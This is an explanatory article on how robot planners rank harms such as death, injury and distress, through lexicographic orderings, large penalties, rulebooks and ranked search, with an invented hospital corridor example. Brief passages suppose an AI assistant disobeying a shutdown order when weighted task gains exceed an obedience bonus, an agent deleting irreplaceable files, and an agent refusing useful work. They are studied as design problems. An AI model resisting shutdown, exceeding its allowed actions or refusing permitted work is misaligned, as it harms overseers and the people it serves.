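# Lexicographic and infinite-penalty cost functions for safety-critical robots: how they are written and where they break down

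## How a robot weighs harms: the background and a worked example

In robotics, a cost function is a rule that gives each outcome or plan a number, or a list of numbers, which the robot tries to keep low. The number is usually a sum of terms for things like distance, time, energy and closeness to obstacles. A robot that works near people also has to count harm to them, and harms differ in kind. Designers want to forbid the robot from killing anyone, but accept that it will sometimes startle or delay people and, very rarely, bruise someone. A lexicographic cost function ranks the harms in strict order, so that no reduction in distress can make up for a higher probability of death. An infinite-penalty cost function gives death an infinite cost or, in practice, a very large one. There are alternatives to both, and both cause problems when every available plan has some small chance of killing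 someone.

### From goals to costs

LaValle, in *Planning Algorithms*, a standard textbook, compares a cost function to a taxi meter that runs while the robot carries out its plan. For a plan of K actions the fare is

L = l(x₁, u₁) + l(x₂, u₂) + … + l(x_K, u_K) + l_F(x_F)

where x₁ is the state of the world at the first step, u₁ is the robot's action there, and l_F is a last charge that depends on where the plan ends. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest total. Books on artificial intelligence more often speak of rewards, which the machine tries to make large. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

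When the outcome of a plan is uncertain, the robot uses the expected cost, which is the average of the possible costs, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 50 points has an expected cost of 5. The route planner in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) uses expected costs. For each stretch between two waypoints, it adds up the length, the number of people the robot expects to find at the far end, and the battery charge it expects to use, with coefficients that set the importance of each term. A search algorithm then returns the route with the lowest expected total. That route may not turn out to be the best one, because the actual crowd may differ from the forecast.

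The standard model of step-by-step choice under chance is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

MDP = (S, A, P, c)

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and c(s, a) the cost of that action there. A policy is a rule that tells the robot which action to take in each state:

π : S → A

The textbook chapter *Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot on a grid of 100 squares. The robot moves in its intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Each bump into the outer wall adds one point to its cost. A policy assigns one of four actions to each square, so there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible policies. The best policy has the lowest expected cost from every starting square.

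A robot that works indefinitely can run up an infinite total, which would make all its policies look alike. Planners therefore often use a discount factor γ, a number of at least zero and below one, which shrinks costs for each step they lie in the future:

J = c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …

The discounted sum stays finite as long as the costs do, but discounting also reduces the weight of serious harms that are only seconds away. If γ = 0.99 and the robot takes twenty steps a second, a death five seconds (100 steps) ahead gets only 37 percent of the weight of a death now.

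A penalty is a cost that the designer adds when a forbidden event occurs. If the penalty is M, the expected cost of a plan becomes

E[c] + M × P(forbidden event)

A constraint, by contrast, is a condition that a plan must meet to be allowed at all, whatever its cost:

minimise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

where D is some second quantity, such as the expected number of collisions, and d its limit. An MDP with such conditions attached is a constrained MDP. Penalties and constraints can coincide. LaValle charges an infinite final cost to any plan that misses the goal, so that the search discards it, and calls this "just a trick" for writing a constraint as a cost. The trick is harmless there because each of these plans either reaches the goal or misses it, with no probabilities in between.

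Lexicographic order, or strict ranking, compares lists of costs as a dictionary orders words. The first entry decides, and later entries count only when all earlier ones are equal. List a beats list b if, for some place k,

a₁ = b₁, …, aₖ₋₁ = bₖ₋₁ and aₖ < bₖ

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a small example in which a machine takes four steps and certain moves carry a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event. From one starting point, the route with more reward is also more dangerous, so the best policy takes the safer route. From another, both routes are equally safe, so the best policy takes the one with more reward. In general, assigning each outcome a single number cannot reproduce this strict ranking of safety above reward, because the ranking violates the continuity axiom, which assumes that some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly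 as good as a middle one.

### Why death, injury and distress do not fit one sum easily

Robots in use today mix forbidden and graded costs. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, represents the surroundings as a costmap. Nav2's *Environmental Representation* describes the costmap as a grid of cells that the planner searches for a route. The code in Marder-Eppstein's *Nav2 Navigation Stack* sets free space at 0, lets graded costs rise to 252 and reserves 254 for a "lethal obstacle", a term that covers walls and people alike.

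A second component steers the robot along the route. According to Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, it generates 1,000 slightly different trajectories by default, each 2.8 seconds long. It adds up the costs of each trajectory and blends the trajectories, giving more weight to those with lower costs. A trajectory that ends in a collision has a penalty of 1,000,000 and a position too close to an obstacle has a penalty of 300, while the weights for reaching the goal and keeping to the path are between 5 and 10. A separate validator checks the blended trajectory for collisions over the next two seconds. The package therefore combines graded costs, a large finite penalty and a check outside the cost function.

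Research planners for crowded places also count discomfort. *Bi3* (2026) adds a term that grows as the robot intrudes on someone's personal space, a rough proxy for distress. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) gives a walking robot a weighted reward for keeping a comfortable distance from people, and a constraint with a limit of zero on coming within 0.8 metres of any obstacle. This is close to the separation of discomfort from harm that designers want, but the constraint forbids nearness, and most near passes hurt nobody.

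*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) uses a heavy weight instead. The term for people has a weight of 1,000,000, and the terms for the goal and the path have weights of 1,000 to 5,000. The robot hit nobody in 300 simulated corridor runs, but in the densest crowd it ran out of time in 59 percent of runs. A planner that treated pedestrians as fixed points collided in 82 percent of runs in that crowd. Zero collisions in 300 runs is weak evidence about rare events, since it is compatible with a true collision rate of nearly one percent.

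The planner in Mundane penalises trajectories through a pedestrian's zone but never rejects them, so the large weight is not a ban, and Mundane does not claim that it is. The penalty also shrinks with distance. At 2.4 metres directly to a pedestrian's side, it is about 335 points per planning step, the same as the basic goal term adds when the robot ends up a third of a metre further from its destination. Any finite weight fixes a rate at which the robot will trade one term against another. If a designer makes one death equal to a billion points of distress, the robot will accept an extra one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone whenever this prevents more than one point of distress.

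Some people find that trade reasonable, since everyone accepts tiny risks for convenience. Others think a machine should never make it. Forbidding every plan that might kill isn't a simple solution, because when a robot is near a frail person, every plan, including standing still, has some probability of causing death. None of the planners above addresses the question directly, because they measure collisions and distances instead of death.

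Write p for a plan's probability of death and G for its graded cost, the expected cost of injury and distress together. Designers then have five ways to encode the prohibition:

- Under a strict ranking, the robot compares the pairs (p, G) in lexicographic order, with death on the first priority level.
- With a penalty, it minimises G + M × p, where M is infinite or very large.
- With a risk cap, it minimises G among the plans whose p stays below a stated number.
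- On a single scale, it minimises G + V × p, where V is the price of a death. V may come from the value of a statistical life, the money a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death.
- With a safety layer, the prohibition stays out of the cost function altogether, and a separate mechanism limits or overrides the robot's chosen action.

A finite penalty M and a price V enter the same formula, but they are set differently. A designer picks M large enough that a death outweighs the other harms in every comparison likely to arise. V is an estimate of what people would give up for safety, and with it other harms will sometimes outweigh a death.

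### A robot and a patient in a corridor

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A delivery robot in a hospital meets a frail patient in a narrow corridor. It can wait until the patient has gone by, pass slowly or pass fast. Waiting has risks, because the patient has to get around the robot, which blocks part of the corridor. This keeps the patient on their feet longer, and they may fall. Waiting is also the most distressing option for someone who does not know what the robot will do next. Passing fast gives the patient no time to worry, but a collision would be much harder than at low speed.

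An injury counts for 10,000 points and distress is already in points, so the graded cost of a plan is 10,000 times the expected number of injuries, plus the distress. For WAIT, the graded cost is 10,000 × 0.000002 + 10 = 10.02.

| Plan | Probability of death | Expected injuries | Distress (points) | Graded cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 10.02 |
| PASS SLOWLY | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1.01 |
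| PASS FAST | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0.20 |

As an MDP, this example has one state and three actions, and the discount factor has no effect. Delay is left out of the table to keep it short; it would be another priority level, below those shown.

The lower a plan's graded cost, the higher its probability of death, so no plan is best on both. Compared with WAIT, PASS SLOWLY adds one death in ten billion encounters and PASS FAST adds 490. If a hospital group's robots had 10,000 such encounters a day, always passing slowly instead of waiting would cause one additional death in about 2,700 years, while always passing fast would cause one every five or six years. PASS SLOWLY also causes the fewest injuries, half as many as WAIT, even though it causes slightly more deaths than WAIT.

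### Asimov's laws and the first attempt to program them

The idea of ranking a robot's duties comes from fiction. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Isaac Asimov credited the three laws to a conversation with the editor John W. Campbell in December 1940, while Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's stories. Asimov first stated all three together in *Runaround* (1942). The First Law is that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second is that it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third is that it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other two.

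The "unless" clauses create three strict priority levels: harm to humans, then disobedience, then damage to the robot. But the First Law uses the single word "harm" for death, injury and distress, so all three share a level, and the law gives no guidance for choosing between a small chance of one and a certainty of another.

*Runaround* departs from the ranking by keeping the First Law strictly on top but combining the Second and Third in something like a weighted sum. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool surrounded by dangerous gas. They gave the order casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in that model because it was expensive. In the story's physics, each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the stronger potential determines what it does. Speedy runs in circles at the distance from the pool where the two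 potentials balance. When the engineers release more gas, they only change that distance. One of them finally walks out into the lethal sunlight, and the First Law overrides everything else.

Half a century later, in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to build "do no harm" into a working type of planner. Their agents included both software and physical robots. In one of their cautionary cases, a program told to free disk space deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape.

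"The First Law of Robotics" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) defines two kinds of instruction. The first, dont-disturb(C), requires that if condition C holds at the start, no action in the plan may make it false. It overrides human orders. The second, restore(C), lets the agent make C false temporarily if it makes C true again by the end of the plan, and the human's goal takes precedence over it. Safety therefore ranks first, the human's goal second and tidiness third. Under dont-disturb, the agent must avoid creating new violations but need not repair existing ones, so any set of dont-disturb instructions is consistent.

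Before the planner adds an action, it checks each effect against each constraint. If it finds a threat, it can show that the damage was already there at the start, prevent the circumstances in which the action does damage, do something else that keeps the constraint satisfied, or refuse the action. In the disk example, the file exists and deletion always removes it, so the first two options fail. The agent must copy the file to tape or leave it alone.

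Weld and Etzioni considered and rejected a utility function that would have scored every state of the world. A planner that looks for the best plan may have to examine every possible plan, whereas theirs could stop at the first one that reached the goal and broke no constraint. This speed depended on strong assumptions: the agent knows the initial state completely, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a fully predictable effect. They also left the "through inaction" half of the First Law mostly aside. They warned that an agent with that duty might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

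The corridor example violates those assumptions. Weld and Etzioni's planner cannot use a number such as 1.0 × 10⁻⁹. If a designer listed the patient's death as an effect of all three actions, the robot would refuse all three, including waiting. If the designer listed it as an effect of none, the constraint would exclude nothing. *Beyond Asimov* describes a similar difficulty with applying the laws to real robots, which act with limited resources in uncertain and changing situations. Weld and Etzioni end with a list of open questions that includes how to handle trade-offs without the heavy computation of decision theory and, "most importantly", how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

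## Ranking harms in strict order

A robot that ranks harms in strict order can always choose the plan with the lowest probability of death, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner would refuse all three actions in the corridor. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such rankings for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. They deliberately left out forbidden plans, because the car must still choose the least terrible outcome when every possible outcome is terrible.

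### The case against weights

People who favour a strict ranking object to weights because, if a death has any finite weight, enough distress can outweigh it. The designer can raise the weight, but a robot that works longer or meets more people can still cause enough distress to outweigh a death.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work this argument out for an AI assistant that must shut down when told to. Suppose the designer gives any plan that obeys the order a bonus of γ points. If the assistant has one task, γ only has to exceed the most that it could gain on that task by disobeying. If it has k tasks, it compares

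obey: v(x₁) + … + v(x_k) + γ

disobey: v(y₁) + … + v(y_k)

where v is the value of the result on each task. The possible gain from disobeying grows with k, so γ has to grow too, and no fixed number is large enough for every k. An infinite γ fails for another reason. Infinity plus 3 is no smaller than infinity plus 5, so the assistant can no longer tell a task done well from a task done badly. Benavoli and colleagues therefore keep two numbers. An obedient plan gets the pair (1, total value), a disobedient plan gets (0, total value), and the assistant compares the pairs in lexicographic order.

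Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough steps of a fixed size, however small, will reach any number, however large. The pairs lack this property because no amount of task value makes up for a loss in the first entry, so such utilities are called non-Archimedean.

Many ethical theories give strict priority to avoiding grave wrongs. Benavoli and colleagues define one moral requirement as lexically prior to another if we must uphold the first even when doing so means violating the second any number of times. They would put "do not kill" at the top, alongside complying with shutdown. They are more confident about shutdown because a shutdown command is clear and its effects are easy to model, whereas a literal ban on killing might stop a robot from driving at all.

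A ranking is also easier to specify, because the designer has to decide which harm is worse but not by how much. Censi and colleagues consider it settled that human safety comes first, and the order of everything below it open to discussion. They think engineers should not set the priorities that concern safety and liability alone, and want regulators to set them after a public debate.

### Debreu's proof that one number is not enough

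No formula can replace each pair with a single number and preserve the ranking. The economist Gerard Debreu proved this in 1954, in a paper on when a preference can be represented numerically. Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, give a short version of the proof, which carries over to costs as follows.

1. Suppose some function f gives every pair of death probability p and graded cost G a single number, with lower numbers for better plans.
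2. For any p, a graded cost of 1 beats a graded cost of 2, so f(p, 1) < f(p, 2). The gap between these two numbers is an interval that belongs to p.
3. If q is a higher probability of death than p, every plan with p beats every plan with q, so f(p, 2) < f(q, 1). The intervals of p and q therefore do not overlap.
4. Every interval contains at least one fraction of whole numbers, so every p has a fraction of its own.
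5. It is possible to list all fractions one after another, but not all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so f cannot exist.

Debreu's proof can still apply when the top level of the ranking blends two criteria. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, extends it to orders like that of a car buyer who first compares a blend of safety and mileage, then breaks ties by mileage alone. The extended argument holds if the blend takes a continuum of values and leaves ties at uncountably many of them.

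The proof needs a continuum of options. If there are finitely many, each can always be given a single number that reproduces the ranking, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) show in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. Their example is a filmgoer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats, and numbering the seats from 1 for the worst to 2,000 for the best reproduces the ranking. Moving back one row adds 50 points because each row has 50 seats, and wider rows would require a larger increase. A designer could number the three plans in the corridor the same way, but a cost function also has to work for plans and probabilities that nobody has listed in advance.

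### Expected utility without the continuity axiom

The usual justification for minimising expected cost comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived it from four assumptions about preferences between gambles. In the version that Shakerinava and colleagues use, the four axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
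- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms acts as if they gave each outcome a number and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

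Continuity is the axiom that creates exchange rates between harms. Suppose a robot's delivery can bother nobody, startle the patient, or kill the patient. Continuity requires some nonzero probability of death, however small, at which the robot is indifferent between certainly startling the patient and taking a gamble that will either kill the patient or bother nobody. People who want a strict ranking reject this axiom and can keep the other three.

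In a paper in the 1954 collection *Decision Processes*, Melvin Hausner showed that preferences without continuity still have an expected utility, but each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one. The decision-maker averages each entry separately and compares the resulting lists in lexicographic order. Conversely, every such ranking satisfies the three remaining axioms. Someone who accepts these axioms but refuses to set an exchange rate is therefore committed to a strict ranking of some kind.

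The lists can be changed in more ways than single numbers can without affecting the ranking. If u is a valid list, so is Au + b, where b is any constant list and A is a matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it. For a robot with death on the first level, the designer can add any multiple of the probability of death to the graded cost without changing any choice, but adding even a small multiple of the graded cost to the probability of death would change some choices.

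### One outcome worse than all others

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, found a simple condition under which two are enough. They single out one critically unsafe outcome, o†, which in this setting is a death. Their "Safety First" axiom is

ε o† + (1 − ε) p ≺ q for every ε > 0

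where p and q are any two gambles without a death and ≺ means "is worse than". The robot must prefer the worst safe outcome to any gamble that includes a chance of o†. Injury counts as safe here, so a certain broken hip is better than a perfect delivery with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death.

Giving the avoidance of death absolute priority over other harms breaks continuity. Suppose a safe gamble p is better than another safe gamble q, and mix p with death so that p has probability α. The mixture is worse than q for every α below 1 and better than q at α = 1, so no α makes it exactly as good as q, as continuity would require. Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for gambles among safe outcomes, so the robot can still trade injury, distress and delay against each other.

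Write [α, p] for a plan that avoids death with probability α and leads to p if it does. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that

[α, p] is at least as good as [β, q] exactly when α > β, or α = β and p is at least as good as q.

The robot compares plans by their probability of safety, and looks at what else they offer only if those probabilities are equal.

Combined with Independence, Safety First also ranks plans that both carry some risk. This matters because Safety First alone only compares a risky gamble with a completely safe one, and a robot near a frail person has no completely safe plans. In the corridor, WAIT and PASS SLOWLY share a probability of death of 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, and Independence lets us remove that shared part from the comparison. This leaves a safe gamble and one with a one-in-ten-billion chance of death, and Safety First ranks the safe one higher. Anyone who accepts Independence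 therefore cannot hold both that complete safety is special and that small differences between two risky plans do not matter.

The numbers that represent these preferences are simple. A safe outcome o has the utility (0, u(o)), and a death has the utility (−1, 0). Averaging gives the plan [α, p] the pair

(α − 1, α × u(p))

The safety entry, α − 1, is the negative of the probability of death. The value entry contains an extra factor of α, but this is harmless because the robot compares value entries only when both plans have the same α.

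Shakerinava and colleagues compare this with penalties and caps in a small path-planning example, where cost is the path's length and risk is the share of the path inside an unsafe region. Under the ranking, the robot goes around the region. With a penalty, it cuts through a corner to save distance. With a cap on risk, it may do either, depending on the limit. A cap of zero gives the same path as the ranking, because a risk-free path exists. The corridor has no risk-free path, so a cap of zero would rule out every path there.

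### Ranking over many steps

To extend the pairs to a robot that takes many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness: past events do not change preferences about the future, except for final events, after which nothing more matters. If an ordinary event e comes before a future τ, the utilities are

safety entry: u₁(e, τ) = u₁(τ)

value entry: u₂(e, τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ)

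where r(e) is the reward for the event and γ(e) works like a discount factor. A safe final event has the pair (0, r(e)) and a fatal one has (−1, 0).

Suppose a robot earns 5 points now, and its future has a 1 percent probability of death and a value entry of 2. With γ = 0.9, the whole sequence has a safety entry of −0.01 and a value entry of 0.99 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.75. Points earned now count only in the futures where nobody dies, so a thousand successful deliveries followed by a death have the same utility as an immediate death.

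The safety entry has no discount, so a death an hour from now counts as much as a death now. But because a fatal event is final, every continuation after it has the same utility. After one death, this robot would be indifferent between stopping and killing a second person. To avoid that, a designer needs the more general version of the theory, in which the safety entry can add up deaths.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, in a model with finitely many states and actions, some fixed policy without randomness is optimal from every starting state. In each state, the proof keeps only the actions that are best for the first entry, then, among those, the actions that are best for the next, and so on. Each stage is an ordinary MDP, for which the result was already known. In a constrained MDP, by contrast, the best policy may have to choose at random and may depend on where the robot starts.

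The policy theorem does not cover the safety model, because it assumes a multiplier below one for every entry and the safety entry has a multiplier of exactly one. A smaller multiplier would let the robot improve its safety entry by postponing a death. In a finite model, the proof still works if the value entry has a multiplier below one, because a robot that always takes an action with the lowest achievable probability of eventual death will attain that probability even without a discount.

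Shakerinava and colleagues think that a ranking is appropriate only when the goals cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They propose no new algorithm and describe ranked problems as still hard to solve. They also note that a simpler, single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known and fixed environment.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Traffic involves many more considerations than safety and value. Censi and colleagues handle them with a "rulebook", a finite set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule is a function that takes a possible course of events, including the movements of everyone else on the road, and returns a non-negative number measuring how badly those events violate the rule.

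They advise against yes-or-no rules, because a car sometimes has to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit can measure how long the car exceeds it. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still slows down as much as it can. This puts death and injury on a single scale, and it would need adjusting for frail patients, whom a small knock could kill.

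The priorities need not rank every pair of rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. When the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, this comparison gives the lexicographic order. Otherwise, some outcomes are incomparable, and the developer is free to choose between them.

Censi and colleagues describe a car that comes up behind an obstacle. It can stay blocked, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary and keep a safe distance. Suppose getting past has the highest priority and the rulebook does not rank lane keeping against clearance. Staying blocked is then the worst option, and the other two are incomparable. If the developer ranks clearance above lane keeping, the car crosses the boundary; if the order is reversed, it squeezes past. The planner for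 nuTonomy's Renault Zoe research car chose these paths in tests of the two orders.

Another test shows how much the choice of top-ranked rule matters. Censi and colleagues made the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. With a single rule for all collisions, which measured the expected speed at impact, the car swerved into the opposite lane because it had more room to brake there. They then split the rule in two and ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above collisions caused by others. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved, because that collision would not be its fault.

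Censi and colleagues prove that a developer can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing an existing preference: by adding a priority between two rules, by merging rules of equal rank into one, or by adding a new rule below all the others. Merging can use a weighted sum, so a rulebook can have exchange rates within a level but not between levels. The graded cost in the corridor example is such a weighted sum.

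The cars' production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 in roughly a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. They suggest learning some details, such as how much clearance to leave, from local driving data, and argue that even malicious data could not compromise safety because the safety rules rank higher. This holds only if the safety rules register small risks. If the planner predicts no collision on either of two paths, the paths tie on the collision rule, and the learned clearance determines how close the car passes to a cyclist.

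These rules score courses of events, each of which either contains a death or does not. But a robot in the corridor has to compare probabilities of a death, so its top rule must score plans instead.

### What the ranking chooses in the corridor

When the probability of death is on the top level, the robot waits, regardless of the graded costs. Waiting leads to one fewer death per ten billion encounters than passing slowly. Nobody could check that difference by observation, since telling the two death rates apart would take roughly 800 billion encounters with each plan.

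The order of the lower levels would matter if the three probabilities of death were equal. A robot that ranks injury above distress would then pass slowly, which causes the fewest injuries. A robot that adds injury and distress would pass fast, which has the lowest graded cost. But exact ties are rare when the probabilities are estimates for real people in corridors, so the top level decides almost every choice unless the designer allows some slack.

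For each death the robot prevents by waiting instead of passing slowly, it causes about 10,000 additional nonfatal injuries and 90 billion points of distress. Fatal injuries are already included in the probability of death. Anyone who holds that preventing a death is lexically prior to preventing injuries has to accept this, and would have to accept it even if the number of injuries were ten million.

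## How strict rankings are computed in motion planners

The robot in the corridor can apply a strict ranking to its three plans by comparing them one by one, but a motion planner has to choose among a continuum of trajectories, often several times a second. Most optimisation software minimises a single number, and by Debreu's theorem no single number can represent a strict ranking of such a continuum. Engineers who have a model of the robot and its surroundings therefore solve the problem one level at a time, search a network of routes using lists of costs, round the costs so that a single number can represent the ranking, or change the weights during the computation.

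### One level at a time

The most common method is the preemptive scheme, which turns a ranked problem into a series of ordinary ones:

1. Find the lowest value that the top cost c₁ can take, and call it c₁*.
2. Among the plans with c₁ = c₁*, find the lowest value of c₂.
3. Freeze that value as well, move on to c₃, and continue to the last level.

The problem at level i is

minimise cᵢ(x) subject to c₁(x) = c₁*, …, cᵢ₋₁(x) = cᵢ₋₁*

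where x is the plan. Each frozen value is a constraint, so nothing on a lower level can make a higher level worse. In the corridor, the robot would be finished after the first problem, because only WAIT has the lowest probability of death.

Du, Zhou and Schoellig (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks*, ran a version of the scheme on a real robot with a wheeled base and a six-joint arm, ranking the arm's task above the base's. Ten times a second, the controller plans one second ahead for the arm, works out how closely the hand can follow its target, and then moves the base as far as it can without adding to the hand's error. When the robot held out a ball for someone to take, the base kept moving towards the next person and stopped just before it would have pulled the hand away. The robot finished a series of deliveries 2.3 times faster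 than with a controller that did one task at a time. Computation averaged 63 milliseconds per cycle.

Du and colleagues let the hand's error exceed its frozen value by a small tolerance, a form of slack. Raising the tolerance from 1 millimetre to 1 centimetre helped the base but increased the hand's average error from 3.07 to 3.42 millimetres. Even the smaller tolerance did not keep the actual error below 1 millimetre, because the constraint applies to the predicted movement, and the robot does not move exactly as predicted.

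Du and colleagues also had to soften collision avoidance, which is a hard constraint in their mathematical formulation. On the real robot, sensor noise and disturbances could leave no plan that met every constraint, and the controller would then fail completely. They therefore replaced the constraint with an added cost for coming too close to obstacles. Tuned weights determine how this cost compares with the others, so the requirement that matters most to bystanders became part of a weighted sum.

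The preemptive scheme needs a separate optimisation for every level, each with more constraints than the one before. It can also commit too early. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle equally safely on the left or the right, but only the right leads to its destination. An optimiser that improves a plan in small steps may settle on the left at the top level. The frozen value permits both sides, but the lower levels cannot switch to the right in small steps, because the intermediate plans would hit the obstacle and violate the constraint.

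### Ranked search on a network of routes

An exact search avoids this problem if the planner restricts the robot to a network of positions joined by short paths. In *A Lexicographic Search Method for Multi-Objective Motion Planning*, Shan and Englot (2019) adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes. The ordinary algorithm records the cost of the best known route to each position and always extends the route with the lowest cost. The ranked version records a list of costs for each position and compares the lists in lexicographic order. With K priority levels, the search takes at most about K times as long as with one.

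In their main tests, the top cost was the distance a vehicle travelled in view of a hostile threat, and the next was total distance. They compared the ranked search with a weighted sum. With weights of 0.9 on exposure and 0.1 on distance, avoiding a metre of exposure is worth up to nine metres of detour. The sum found the best-ranked route in only one of three examples.

The ranked search works well here because ties are common. Much of the map is out of the threat's sight, so many routes have exactly the same exposure, and the planner chooses between them by distance. Near a frail patient, exact ties are rare, so distance would almost never affect the choice.

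*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2025) extends ranked search to teams of robots. Its example is a warehouse in which human safety ranks above delivery time, and delivery time above energy. The algorithm first finds the best-ranked route for each robot on its own. If two robots would collide, it creates two versions of the problem, each barring a different robot from that place at that moment, and replans the barred robot's route. It always continues with the version whose total cost ranks best.

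On ten standard maps, the ranked search solved some problems with 35 robots and three costs, while the competing methods failed with more than 25 robots. With four to ten costs, only the ranked search solved any problems within the time limit. The competing methods had a harder task because they approximate the whole range of possible trade-offs before choosing one, which is unnecessary when the ranking is known in advance.

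Both searches assume that each move has only one possible outcome. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) handle ranked costs in an MDP, where a move can have several possible outcomes. They also let the designer score a plan by its most dangerous move instead of the sum over all moves, because one hazardous move can be unacceptable however safe the others are.

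The usual calculation, which works out the expected cost of a state from the expected costs of the states that follow it, doesn't work for this score. Suppose the next step costs 3 and the worst step after it will cost 0 or 6, with equal probability. The expected cost of the worst step overall is (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. But the usual calculation takes the larger of 3 and the expected later cost, which is also 3, so it gives 3. Zhang and colleagues solve this by including the worst cost so far in the description of the state. They also found that once a robot has taken a step that costs 5, any number of further steps that cost 5 or less add nothing to the score on that level, so the robot can go round in circles and never reach its goal. They prevent this by limiting the number of steps.

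### Rounding the violations

A strict ranking of exact costs can choose a plan because of a difference too small to matter. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) give the example of two plans with costs of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The ranking picks the first plan because its top-level cost is 0.001 lower, even though its second-level cost is 98 higher.

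One planner for self-driving cars sorts the violations of each rule into numbered intervals and compares only the numbers. Zero means no violation, and higher numbers are worse. Driving 0.5 km/h over the speed limit can then count the same as driving 1 km/h over, while 10 km/h over still counts as much worse.

After this rounding, each level has a finite number of values, so a single number can reproduce the ranking, as Osborne and Rubinstein's seat numbers do in the cinema. Halder and colleagues give each level its own block of binary digits within one integer. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, and progress ranks above staying in the lane. The collision rule has the values 0 and 1 and needs one digit. Progress runs from 0 to 6 and needs three, and lane keeping runs from 0 to 3 and needs two. The score is

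s = 2⁵ × collision + 2² × progress + lane

because five digits come after the collision digit and two come after the progress digits. A collision adds 32, while the worst values on both lower levels add only 4 × 6 + 3 = 27.

| What the car does | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
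| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stays in its lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The car overtakes and returns to its lane. The planner searches for the lowest score by trying out random trajectories, as Nav2's controller does. The score jumps from one whole number to the next, but this method does not need it to change smoothly.

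Rounding can also change the ranking. The trajectory that gets furthest makes slightly more progress than the one with a score of 6, so it would rank higher on exact costs. But both fall into the same progress interval, so lane keeping decides between them and reverses their order. Halder and colleagues call this order inversion, and use order relaxation for cases where rounding only turns a strict preference into a tie.

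The effect of rounding was measured on a point that moves along a line for eight steps, a system simple enough for the exact optimum to be calculated. At each step, the point must be below or above a random threshold, and earlier steps rank higher. In one case, rounding allowed a larger violation of the second requirement in order to meet the third, which a strict ranking would never allow. Over 10,000 random cases, the additional violation fell steadily as the total number of intervals rose from 8 to 160. Using the same number of intervals on every level worked best once there were at least 40 in total. This is good evidence that finer rounding approximates the exact ranking, but a point on a line is far simpler than traffic.

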